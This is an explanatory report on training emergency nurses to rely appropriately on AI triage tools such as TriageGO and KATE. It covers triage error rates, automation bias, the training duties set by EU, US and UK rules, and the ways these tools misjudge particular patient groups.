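# Training clinicians to use AI triage tools: course content, competence testing and effects on reliance

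## AI triage tools and the problem of how far to rely on them

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when more people need care than the staff can see at once. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this within minutes of the patient's arrival, relying only on a look at the patient, a few questions about what is wrong, and vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and blood pressure. The nurse then assigns a triage category, usually one of five. In the American system described by ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, patients in the two most urgent categories see a doctor within minutes, and patients in the two least urgent often go to a separate area for quick treatment. The 50 to 70% of patients in the middle category face long waits.

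An AI triage tool is software that uses a model fitted to the records of past patients to recommend an urgency category or estimate a patient's risk at first contact. The nurse accepts the recommendation or overrides it by assigning a different category. Either the tool or the nurse can be right when the other is wrong, so the nurse needs some way of knowing how far to rely on the tool.

### Triage scales and their errors

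According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). The nurse works through four questions. A patient who needs a life-saving intervention goes into level 1, and a patient with a high-risk presentation into level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the visit will take, such as laboratory tests, an X-ray or intravenous fluids. According to teaching material from TTUHSC, a health sciences university in Texas, no resources means level 5, one means level 4, and more than one means level 3. Last, the nurse checks vital signs and considers moving a level 3 patient up to level 2 if the values are dangerous.

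In the Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe, the nurse picks one of 52 flowcharts to match the main complaint, such as "Headache" or "Shortness of breath", and goes down a ranked list of signs called discriminators (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017, *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*). The discriminator the nurse selects determines the category. Unlike ESI, the system sets a maximum wait for a doctor in each colour-coded category: 0 minutes for red, 10 for orange, 60 for yellow, 120 for green and 240 for blue.

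Nurses make mistakes with both scales. Under-triage means assigning a less urgent category than the reference standard gives, and over-triage a more urgent one. The reference standard is the judgement or outcome used to score the decision as right or wrong, and the choice of standard affects the error rate a good deal. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, based theirs on what happened after triage in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian hospitals. They counted level 3 patients who went on to need a critical intervention as under-triaged, and level 2 or 3 patients who used fewer than two resources as over-triaged. By this measure nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients, 3.3% under and 28.9% over, and recognised only 66% of the critically ill. The standard relies on hindsight, since nurses cannot know at triage exactly which tests a doctor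 will order. Zachariasse and her co-authors used a different standard in three Dutch and Portuguese hospitals and found under-triage in 6.2 to 14.1% of adults and over-triage in 26.9 to 44.0%. The sizes of the two sets of figures cannot be compared, but over-triage is far more common than under-triage in both.

Under-triage harms patients mainly by delaying their care. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same hospitals, examined 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, doctors ordered blood-pressure drugs after about 118 minutes for those who were under-triaged and 85 minutes for those who were correctly triaged. Under-triaged patients with a tear in the aorta waited nine minutes longer for a scan order and stayed about an hour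 longer in the department. For one type of heart attack, the difference was under a minute, probably because every department had a standing protocol for nurses to get a heart tracing quickly. The study is observational, and although the researchers adjusted for vital signs and the main complaint, puzzling symptoms could have caused both the low triage category and some of the delay.

Over-triage is less visible than under-triage because the harm falls on other patients. A patient with a minor problem who is assigned to level 2 takes a bed and a doctor's attention that someone sicker may need, and too many patients in the middle category add to crowding. A nurse therefore cannot make triage safe by moving every doubtful case up a level.

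### From the patient to the recommendation

A hypothetical 71-year-old man walks into a hospital with abdominal pain, a fast pulse and slightly low blood pressure. The hospital uses TriageGO, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins developed and the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter now sells. The nurse questions him and takes his vital signs, as nurses did before the tool was introduced. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happens next. Its corresponding author, Scott Levin, helped develop the tool.

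The software takes his age and sex, how he arrived, his main complaint, five vital signs and his active medical problems. According to Beckman Coulter's product page, *TriageGO*, medical history is included only if it is available. The model then estimates the probability of three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), admission to hospital, and emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit, transfer or discharge him.

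Fixed thresholds convert the probabilities into a triage level. If the man's risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the recommendation is level 1 or 2. Otherwise, his probability of admission determines whether it is 3, 4 or 5. Suppose it is 3. Within seconds, the nurse sees that number in the health record, with reasons in ordinary language. The reasons come from a method called Shapley Additive Explanations, which calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. For this man, they might be his age and pulse. They explain the model's calculation and are not a diagnosis.

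The nurse decides the patient's triage level. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the tool's introduction in three hospitals, nurses marked whether they agreed with the tool's recommendation and then entered a level of their own. A nurse who thinks a man looks grey and is breathing hard can enter level 2, even if the tool recommended a different level.

She has good reason to. The nurses' association says in its handbook that a nurse may be able to identify a patient who needs immediate life-saving treatment from appearance, effort of breathing, pulse quality and skin alone. TriageGO's listed inputs cover these signs only through numbers such as the breathing and pulse rates. KATE, another AI triage tool, can have the advantage over a nurse because it draws on the patient's existing record, which she may not have time to read. TechTarget's *Using AI to support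 nurses managing ED triage* gives the example of a patient who reports a fever but does not mention having sickle cell disease, which makes the fever more dangerous. KATE can flag the disease to the nurse.

A triage level may also mean slightly different things to the nurse and in the tool. Under ESI, a nurse separates levels 3, 4 and 5 by the resources a patient is expected to need, whereas TriageGO uses the probability of admission. A patient who needs blood tests and a scan but will almost certainly go home could be level 3 under ESI and level 4 under TriageGO. Some disagreements between nurse and tool reflect this difference rather than a clinical mistake. They still matter because the tool can change the level of many patients. In the three hospitals, the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4% after the tool was introduced.

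Computerised triage is older than AI triage. Software for the Manchester system also shows a category, which the nurse can overrule, as *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* points out. But that category follows from a written rule. The same discriminator always leads to the same level, and a nurse who disagrees can find the line in the flowchart that she thinks is wrong. TriageGO's model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees fitted to past records. A nurse cannot read through it in the same way, so she has to judge its reliability from its past performance and from the patient in front of her.

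Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are learned models as well, but they generate text and can work from a nurse's free-text notes. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that conventional machine learning was highly consistent in scoring urgency, while generative AI was faster and tended to over-triage. The habits clinicians learn with one kind of tool may therefore be wrong for the other.

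### When the tool is right and when it is wrong

Once there is a reference standard, every decision with an AI triage tool falls into one of four combinations.

| | Nurse follows the recommendation | Nurse overrides the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified override |

Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation. If the man with abdominal pain has a leaking aorta and belongs in level 2, the nurse who accepts level 3 has over-relied. Under-reliance is overriding or ignoring a correct recommendation. TechTarget reports a probable case from UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, where a nurse disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. The account is second-hand, from a manager at a hospital group that was expanding its use of the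 tool, and the seizure does not prove that the higher category was right on the evidence at the time. Warnings about AI mistakes do nothing to prevent under-reliance.

The table simplifies overrides, because with five triage categories a nurse can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose the wrong category. For example, if the tool recommends level 4, the reference standard is level 2 and the nurse enters level 3, the nurse is right to reject the recommendation but still under-triages the patient.

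Calibrated reliance means relying on the tool as far as its reliability for the kind of case at hand warrants. In practice, it shows as accepting correct recommendations and overriding wrong ones. For example, a tool might be very good with chest pain in adults but poor with patients who cannot describe their symptoms, and a nurse with calibrated reliance would check its recommendations more carefully for the second group. Researchers often use the term "appropriate reliance" for the case-by-case version, which they assess by checking whether the tool was right in each decision and whether the person followed it. A nurse can make an error by this measure even when her reliance is calibrated. If she accepts a wrong recommendation after a reasonable check, and recommendations of that type are nearly always right, the decision counts as an error although her general policy may have been sound.

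Trust is an attitude towards the tool, while reliance is behaviour. A nurse who thinks poorly of the software may still follow it because the waiting room is full and justifying an override takes extra time. A colleague who admires it may still override it when a patient looks worse than their numbers. A questionnaire after a course can detect a change in trust, but detecting a change in reliance requires examining the nurses' decisions.

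### Why nurses follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own sound judgement. For example, a nurse might see that a woman with chest pain is sweating and struggling to speak, and judge her to be level 2, but enter level 4 because the AI tool recommends it. Over-reliance can also come from a lack of clinical knowledge. A newly qualified nurse may accept the same recommendation because she does not know that the signs are dangerous. A lesson on chest pain would help her more than one on the psychology of automation.

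Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A nurse who has seen several hundred sensible recommendations may begin to glance at the next one and press "agree" without looking at the patient. Because most of the recommendations are right, this can go on for months without a bad outcome to expose it. Someone who checked only whether the final triage categories were correct would also miss it.

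Both can lead to two types of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the nurse entered level 4 for the woman with chest pain. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For instance, KATE includes an early warning for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse who is used to the warning might not consider sepsis in a confused, feverish man because no warning appeared. Omission errors are harder to train against, because there is no wrong advice to catch and the nurse has to keep looking for problems without being prompted.

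Making nurses more sceptical of a triage tool can reduce over-reliance and still lead to more errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tool recommends the right category for 90 patients in 100. A nurse who follows it every time over-relies in ten cases and never under-relies. She then takes a course on AI failures that leaves her more suspicious but no better at spotting mistakes, and she overrides 20 recommendations more or less at random. On average, two of those 20 were wrong and 18 were right. Her over-reliance has fallen from ten cases to eight, but at least 26 patients now have the wrong category, up from ten. An evaluator who checked only how often she follows wrong recommendations would call the course a success. A course therefore has to show that it reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

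## Who must be trained, and what training is given now

The law largely leaves hospitals to decide whom to train when they install an AI triage tool, what to teach them and whether to test them. The main legal texts and official guidance in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom set no minimum training hours or test for nurses who use such a tool. The EU comes closest, with a rule that hospitals must assign oversight of the tool to trained and competent people, but that rule will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

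### Which triage tools the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists many of these by use. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out police, firefighters and medical aid, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The quoted wording is clumsy, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) adopt the obvious meaning, that an emergency triage system that is not a medical device is high-risk under point 5(d).

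The Commission's examples of high-risk systems under point 5(d) include emergency department software that prioritises patients without making a clinical assessment, and software that listens to an emergency call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening condition. The second example is high-risk even though the call-taker still decides what to do, so a hospital is not exempt from the high-risk rules just because a nurse has the final say. Point 5(d) does not cover software that only transcribes calls, or an AI simulation platform for training first responders. The simulation example suggests that a hospital could use AI-generated practice cases in a course without bringing the practice software under this point. Software that graded nurses for their employer might still be high-risk, because Annex III also lists systems that evaluate workers' performance.

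Many AI triage tools will also be medical devices. In *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke expects this of software that goes beyond sorting patients to give clinical guidance about individuals. A medical device is separately classed as high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I of the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Osborne Clarke says European device law requires this for all but the simplest devices.

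The route affects when the duties begin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The earlier date therefore applies to a triage tool that is not a medical device.

The position is less clear for a triage tool that is a medical device. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, Annex III applies only if Article 6(1) does not, which points to August 2028. Osborne Clarke thinks the same draft means that both routes apply at once. The amending regulation gives this reading some support, because one of its recitals deals with systems that fall under both annexes. But the recital settles only which assessment procedure the manufacturer follows, and the regulation has no separate start date for such systems. The guidelines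 are open for consultation until 23 July 2026 and will not be binding even when final. A hospital that is ready by December 2027 will be on time under either reading.

Lawmakers rejected a proposal to move medical devices to a part of Annex I of the EU AI Act where most of the Act would not apply directly, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed revising device law. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* called that proposal a disruptive shift in how the Act would treat these products.

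Tools already in use may be exempt from the new duties for years. Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that this exemption covers the type and model, so it would still apply if a hospital installed an old model after the start date. They do not explain whether refitting a model on newer patient records counts as a significant change, though manufacturers may refit triage tools as patients and practices change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Many European hospitals are public, but the amendment does not specify which of them count as public authorities.

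### What the Act requires of hospitals and manufacturers

The Act divides duties between a provider and a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as a party that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. With a commercial triage tool, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

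Article 4, on AI literacy, is the only one of the training duties that already applies. It has covered every AI system, whatever its risk, since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they only have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". They must still consider what staff already know, where they will use the system and which people it will affect. But the European Parliament and Council added that nobody has to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular.

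A hospital could probably meet the new Article 4 with a sensible online module on AI, even if it never checked whether nurses had learned anything. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. These may eventually give hospitals some idea of what to teach, but hospitals will still not have to test their staff.

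Article 26(2) is stricter. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hospital cannot show that its staff are competent merely by offering a course. Parliament and the Council did not change this article when they weakened the literacy duty in Article 4, so the standard for people who oversee a triage tool remains the same.

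The Act does not specify who the overseers are, but Article 14 suggests that they should include staff at the triage desk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it in a particular situation, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. In an emergency department, only the triage nurse, or someone working beside her, can override a recommendation before it affects the patient. A hospital might argue that its overseers are a few senior staff who review the tool's results each month, and that triage nurses therefore need only the general literacy measures, but this reading is hard to reconcile with Article 14. It is safer for a hospital to treat every nurse who uses the tool as an overseer.

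Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design and supply the system so that people can oversee it properly, which includes staying aware of automation bias. It does not itself oblige a hospital to teach nurses about that bias. Under Article 9, the manufacturer's risk management measures must also include training for deployers where appropriate. When a hospital buys a tool, it can use both articles to ask the manufacturer for the information its nurses need and for help with the course. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, so a training requirement in those instructions could bind the hospital.

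The manufacturer's oversight duties under the Act could be reduced for triage tools that are medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that the Act's own requirements can be relaxed. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not the hospital's duty under Article 26.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

American device law deals mainly with manufacturers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software counts as a medical device and reviews many of the products that do, but it does not set training requirements for the nurses who use them. Its guidance documents are recommendations. In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026, the FDA cited automation bias as a reason for caution about software used in urgent decisions, when clinicians have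 little time to check the advice. It proposed to address this by regulating the software more closely rather than by training users.

Under the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, manufacturers testing whether people can use a device safely should give participants the kind of training that real users will receive, and let some time pass between the training and the test. If a manufacturer tested its tool with nurses who had spent an hour learning about it, the results may not hold at a hospital whose nurses have had no training.

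The nearest American equivalent to Article 26(2) is voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Education and training is one of its seven elements, and hospitals should fit the training to each person's role. The guidance is not an accreditation standard, so hospitals can ignore it without losing accreditation. The binding federal rule is much more general and does not mention AI. It requires hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to have enough emergency staff who are qualified in emergency care.

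Great Britain is outside the EU AI Act. Its device rules also bind manufacturers. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has published non-binding principles on machine learning with the FDA and Health Canada. The three agencies advise developers to consider how well the clinician and the model perform together, and to give users clear information about the product.

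Hospitals in England have binding duties that were not written for AI but could cover an AI triage tool. The 2014 regulations on health and care providers require staff to be competent to provide care safely and to receive the training their duties call for. An NHS safety standard, DCB0160, also requires an organisation that introduces health software to appoint a clinician as its safety officer, record the hazards and show how it controls them. If the safety officer records over-reliance as a hazard and names training as the control, the hospital must be able to show that the training happened, though the standard leaves the design of the course to the hospital.

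In two 2022 reports, the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, then the body responsible for training the health workforce, recommended that staff receive both general education about AI and training on the particular product they use, but neither report made this training compulsory.

| Text | Binding? | Who has to act | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Yes, now | Hospital and manufacturer | Measures to support staff's AI literacy |
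| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Hospital | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | Yes, from the same dates | Manufacturer | A tool that people can oversee, and training for hospitals where appropriate |
| FDA human factors guidance | No | Manufacturer | User tests that include realistic training |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | No | Hospital | Training suited to each role |
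| English regulations of 2014 | Yes, now | Hospital | The training that staff need for their duties |

Article 14 is the most specific about content, because its list of what overseers must be able to do could serve as a course outline. But it gives no measure of success, so a hospital could teach every item and still not know whether its nurses accept good recommendations and reject bad ones.

### NHS Pathways as a model of compulsory training

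England already requires training for one computerised triage system, NHS Pathways. The software is used by NHS 111, the telephone line for urgent medical problems, and by several ambulance services for emergency calls. Most call handlers are not nurses or doctors. They read out questions, enter the caller's answers, and reach an outcome such as sending an ambulance or advising the caller to see a doctor within a set time. Clinicians wrote the rules that connect the answers to the outcomes, so Pathways is rule-based, like the Manchester software, and not an AI triage tool.

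NHS England licenses the software to the organisations that run the call centres, and training is a condition of using it. New call handlers take a set course and must pass its assessments before they handle calls on their own. Afterwards, auditors listen to a sample of each person's calls and score them against a list of skills, including questioning, listening and correct use of the software. Staff must complete further training when NHS England releases a new version.

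A hospital could copy most of this for an AI triage tool. It could withhold a nurse's login until she passes an assessment, review a sample of her decisions afterwards, and repeat part of the training after an update. Retraining after an update may matter more with a learned model, because the update can change which patients the tool triages incorrectly without changing how the tool looks on screen.

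The audit would have to check different things. A Pathways auditor can compare a call with a written procedure, and a handler who asks the questions properly and follows the software to its outcome has mostly done the job well. A triage nurse, however, has to recognise when the tool's outcome is wrong. If auditors scored nurses on how closely they followed the tool, a nurse who accepted every recommendation, including the dangerous ones, would get the top score. The auditors would need a reference standard for each patient and would have to review accepted recommendations as well as overrides.

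### What nurses receive in practice

UMass Memorial Health began piloting the AI triage tool KATE at two sites in February 2023. Ken Shanahan, its senior director of emergency medicine, told TechTarget that KATE had stood out from competing products partly because nurses needed no additional training. The group was worried about losing nurses and did not want to ask them to learn a whole new system.

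Shanahan seems to have meant training in how to operate the software. KATE takes its information from the intake form and the patient's record, so nurses may have very little to learn about how to operate it. But learning when to doubt a recommendation is much harder than learning to read one. Experienced nurses were concerned about the tool's mistakes and their own liability, so the hospital group's managers worked with the nurses' union to assure them that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE. Article 26(2), which does not apply in Massachusetts, requires both authority and training, and the nurses were given authority but no additional training.

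According to Shanahan, the nurses' doubts faded with use, partly because a patient had a seizure after a nurse had disagreed with KATE. A striking case like this can teach people a lot about the tool, but what they learn depends on which case comes first. If KATE had missed a seizure in its first weeks, the same nurses might have learned to ignore it. A course can show them both cases the tool got right and cases it got wrong.

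Shanahan also reported that the accuracy of triage levels rose from around 55% to between 65% and 70%. This is weak evidence that training is unnecessary, because the figures come from a manager describing his own project, with no comparison group and no account of how the hospital judged accuracy. They also combine the tool's contribution with the nurse's, so they do not show whether nurses catch the tool's mistakes.

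Less is known about training in Shanghai, where nine emergency departments piloted another tool. It takes vital signs from the hospital's computer system, analyses the patient's main complaint and recommends one of four levels, which the nurse can override. In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) invited all 196 eligible triage nurses to answer a questionnaire about their attitudes to the tool and analysed 162 valid replies. To be eligible, a nurse needed six months' experience of emergency triage and three months' experience of the tool. The researchers mention no course in their description of the hospitals and participants, and their questionnaire did not measure training, though the hospitals may well have provided some. Without knowing how much training the nurses had, we cannot tell whether their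 opinions reflect what they were taught or what they learned on the job.

The most recent American survey covers a much broader subject, the technology that nurses need for their jobs. Boston 25 News published the results of this June 2026 survey of 465 registered nurses. Nearly 60% did not feel fully trained on that technology: 52.2% felt "somewhat trained", 5.7% said their training was inadequate, and 1.6% had received none. Just over half (54.1%) said their workplaces were gradually adopting new tools but that training had not kept up.

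The survey is weak evidence about AI triage. Carrington College, which trains nurses and so has an interest in the subject, commissioned it and wrote the article. The respondents were recruited through online survey services, and the questions about training covered workplace technology in general, including electronic records. Nearly a third of the nurses had never used an AI tool at work. Feeling trained also doesn't show competence, since a nurse who has never seen her triage tool fail may feel well prepared.

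Even less information is available about British practice. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* describes a study, run with the University of Oxford, of AI used at patients' first contact with the health service. The researchers are focusing on general practice and primary care, and started from the premise that little is known about how the NHS is using AI for triage or how well it works. Course designers will have almost no existing courses to learn from until hospitals publish what they teach and how nurses perform afterwards.

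## What nurses need to know about the tool

The EU AI Act will require the people who oversee a triage tool to understand its capacities and limitations. Most of what a nurse needs to know is specific to the product she uses. A fact about the tool belongs in her course if it could change what she does with a patient.

| What the nurse should know | What she does differently |
|---|---|
| Which patients the developers left out | Triages those patients without the recommendation |
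| Which information the tool uses | Checks those entries before accepting a level |
| Which signs never reach the tool | Looks for them herself in every patient |
| Which outcome the tool predicts | Recognises disagreements that come from a different definition of urgency |
| Where the thresholds lie | Looks again at patients just below one |
| How often it misses urgent patients and raises false alarms | Knows whether its high or its low recommendations need more checking |
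| Which groups it handles badly | Relies on it less for them |
| Which version is running | Drops habits she learned on the old one |

### Patients, inputs and predictions

Published accuracy figures hold only for the kinds of patient that researchers included. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, compared two language models with nurses on 1,505 children in an Istanbul emergency department. They excluded children who came by ambulance or had an injury, so nurses can't use the results to judge how well either model would triage a child hurt in a fall. Sometimes nurses can't tell at triage whether a patient belongs to the group studied. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (2026) covers models for adults who go on to observation or hospital care, and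 nobody yet knows at triage who those adults will be.

Nurses need to know which inputs the tool uses so they can account for other information themselves. TriageGO's published list has no separate entry for pain, alertness, skin colour or what a relative says. Suppose a daughter reports that her mother was chatting normally an hour ago and now keeps losing her words. The tool can use this if the nurse enters it as the main complaint. But if she has already entered "fall", the recommendation doesn't account for a possible stroke, so the nurse has to consider that herself.

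A triage tool's recommendation may rest on too little information if it appears before the nurse has finished her questions. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) turned the records of 4,041 emergency visits in Boston into simulated triage conversations, then used a simple statistical model to predict the recorded ESI level from the facts disclosed so far. The model's accuracy rose as the patient disclosed more, reaching 59% after ten questions and answers, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level. The simulated patients could disclose only what was in the record, so the experiment leaves out what a nurse learns by looking at the patient.

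The nurse should also know what the developers trained the tool to predict. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (2026) argues that triage is not meant to predict outcomes. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline at once and may go home the same day. A model trained to predict admission could rate this patient as low-risk because similar patients recovered after prompt treatment.

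A language model can also overrate urgency and still miss many of the patients who are admitted. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki. All seven chose more urgent ESI levels, on average, than the doctors had, but GPT-5 in "Instant" mode identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors admitted. Its tendency to over-triage is therefore no reason for a nurse to trust its prediction that a patient can go home.

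### What the score and the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom a tool flags as urgent. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it leaves unflagged. In the Istanbul study, doctors put 129 of the 1,505 children in level 2 and none in level 1. The language model Grok 3 flagged 126 of the 129, a sensitivity of 97.7%. But only 37.2% of the children it flagged were urgent, which implies about 213 false alarms and a specificity of roughly 85%. Most flags were false even at that specificity because non-urgent children outnumbered urgent ones by more than ten to one.

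A nurse can use these figures to decide what to check. If Grok 3 flagged a child as urgent, she would have reason to look at the child, and would often choose a lower urgency level. GPT-4o, the other model, raised fewer false alarms but missed 22 of the 129 urgent children, so its low-urgency recommendations would need more checking.

Overall accuracy does not show how many urgent children a nurse or model misses. The hospital's nurses missed 81 and Grok 3 missed three, even though the nurses matched the doctors' triage level more often (for 53.1% of the children, compared with 47.0% for Grok 3). The doctors who set the reference standard could see the children, but the models could not, and the researchers did not measure how well the doctors agreed with one another.

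Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), six models were 89.1% accurate overall, but half of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that always answered "emergency" would have scored 50%.

Nurses should be just as careful with agreement figures. Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, found that GPT-4 agreed with doctors in Riyadh on 85.6% of patients. Consultants reviewed only the 21 disputed cases, so any mistakes that the doctors and GPT-4 shared went unnoticed.

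Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold, the estimated risk at which the tool recommends a more urgent level. Suppose a tool recommends level 2 when the risk of intensive care or death reaches 10%. Lowering the threshold to 5% would catch more patients who are in danger, but would also move up more patients who are not. With the threshold at 10%, patients at 9% and 11% get different levels although their risks are almost the same. A small worrying sign should be enough to make the nurse reconsider the level of the patient at 9%, but if the screen shows only the level, she cannot tell that this patient nearly qualified for level 2.

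A risk estimate is well calibrated when it matches how often the outcome occurs. "Calibrated reliance" instead describes the nurse's behaviour. If a tool gives 100 patients a 20% risk of admission and about 20 are admitted, its estimates are well calibrated at that level. If 40 are admitted, the tool is underestimating the risk, and so will a nurse who takes "20%" at face value. A tool can be well calibrated and still be useless for sorting patients, as it would be if it gave every patient the department's average risk.

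Language models can also report a confidence level, but nurses should not treat it as a calibrated estimate of risk unless someone has checked it. Zhu and colleagues examined severe under-triage, where a model assigned level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. Among models with enough of these errors to judge, most reported about the same confidence in them as in their correct answers, or more. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the two newest commercial models in the test, reported less confidence in these errors. Low confidence might be a useful warning from those two, but nurses could not assume the same of the other models.

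### Patients for whom the tool is weaker

A triage tool can be much less accurate for a small group of patients without much effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 patients at a hospital speak the local language and 50 do not. If the tool is right for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, its overall accuracy is 88.5%. A nurse who sees only that published figure can't tell that the tool is less reliable for a patient who speaks through a relative.

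There are clinical reasons to expect such gaps. A pulse that is normal in a toddler would be alarming in an adult, so a model fitted mainly to adults may misjudge children. Older people can have a serious infection without a fever, and some take drugs that keep the pulse slow. A heart attack may present as nausea and tiredness, which the nurse then enters as the main complaint. When the patient and nurse don't share a language, the complaint may be one vague word. The hospital has to find out from the manufacturer or its own records whether a given tool assesses these patients accurately.

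A tool can perform worst where mistakes matter most. Nedos and colleagues also asked the models to choose a clinic for each patient. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, but it scored 0.19 for the shock room, which takes the sickest patients, compared with 0.87 for ophthalmology. The score runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed patients and wrongly assigned ones.

Gender is another source of error, and the direction of the error depends on the model. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five language models thousands of case descriptions based on the Boston records, then repeated each case with the patient's gender and first name changed. The recommended level changed in 9.9% of pairs with GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% with Nemotron-3-Super. When DeepSeek-V3.1's two recommendations differed, the woman got the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. With Nemotron-3-Super, the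 man got it slightly more often, and with two other models the split was nearly even.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost equally well calibrated for men and women when the researchers compared its output with hospital admissions. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report equal calibration even if its tool gave women lower urgency ratings than men with the same symptoms. Nurses who use such a tool should double-check its low urgency ratings for women.

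Hospitals often have too few patients in a group to measure how well the tool performs for that group. Instructors should then tell nurses that its performance there is unknown, instead of giving them the overall figure.

### How the tool can fail

A nurse measures an oxygen level of 88% in a man with a cough but types 98. The tool recommends triage level 4, which may be reasonable for a reading of 98%. Nurses can catch this kind of error by reading the entries back before accepting a low-urgency level, especially when the patient looks worse than the recommendation suggests.

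The effect of a blank field is less predictable. In Thessaloniki, staff mostly skipped vital signs in patients with clearly minor problems. A model fitted to records like these could learn to treat a blank as a sign of good health, which would be dangerous when the nurse was too busy to take the reading. Missing data can also make a tool rate patients as more urgent than they are. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service in January 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. For patients who could safely stay at home, over-triage rose from 34.4% to 95.3% when the researchers left out vital signs, examination findings and test results. But for diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency, the tool rated the urgency too low in five of 16 answers with those data and in none of 16 without them.

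Nurses also need to know that the tool is least reliable for rare presentations, because it was trained on few examples of them. Suppose a 28-year-old woman with Marfan syndrome, an inherited weakness of the connective tissue, comes in with back pain and normal vital signs. Her aorta may be tearing, but few patients like her appear in any hospital's records, and a tool that relies on her age, pulse and complaint may recommend level 4. A nurse who suspects a tear should act on that suspicion despite the tool's recommendation.

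Trying the tool on a few textbook emergencies will not reveal this kind of weakness. ChatGPT Health recognised stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta in all 128 answers, so a nurse who had tried only these would have thought it never missed an emergency. But it under-triaged worsening asthma and ketoacidosis, where the danger lay in how the illness was developing, in 33 of 64 answers. That 51.6% error rate comes from only two scenarios, so it is weak evidence about other illnesses.

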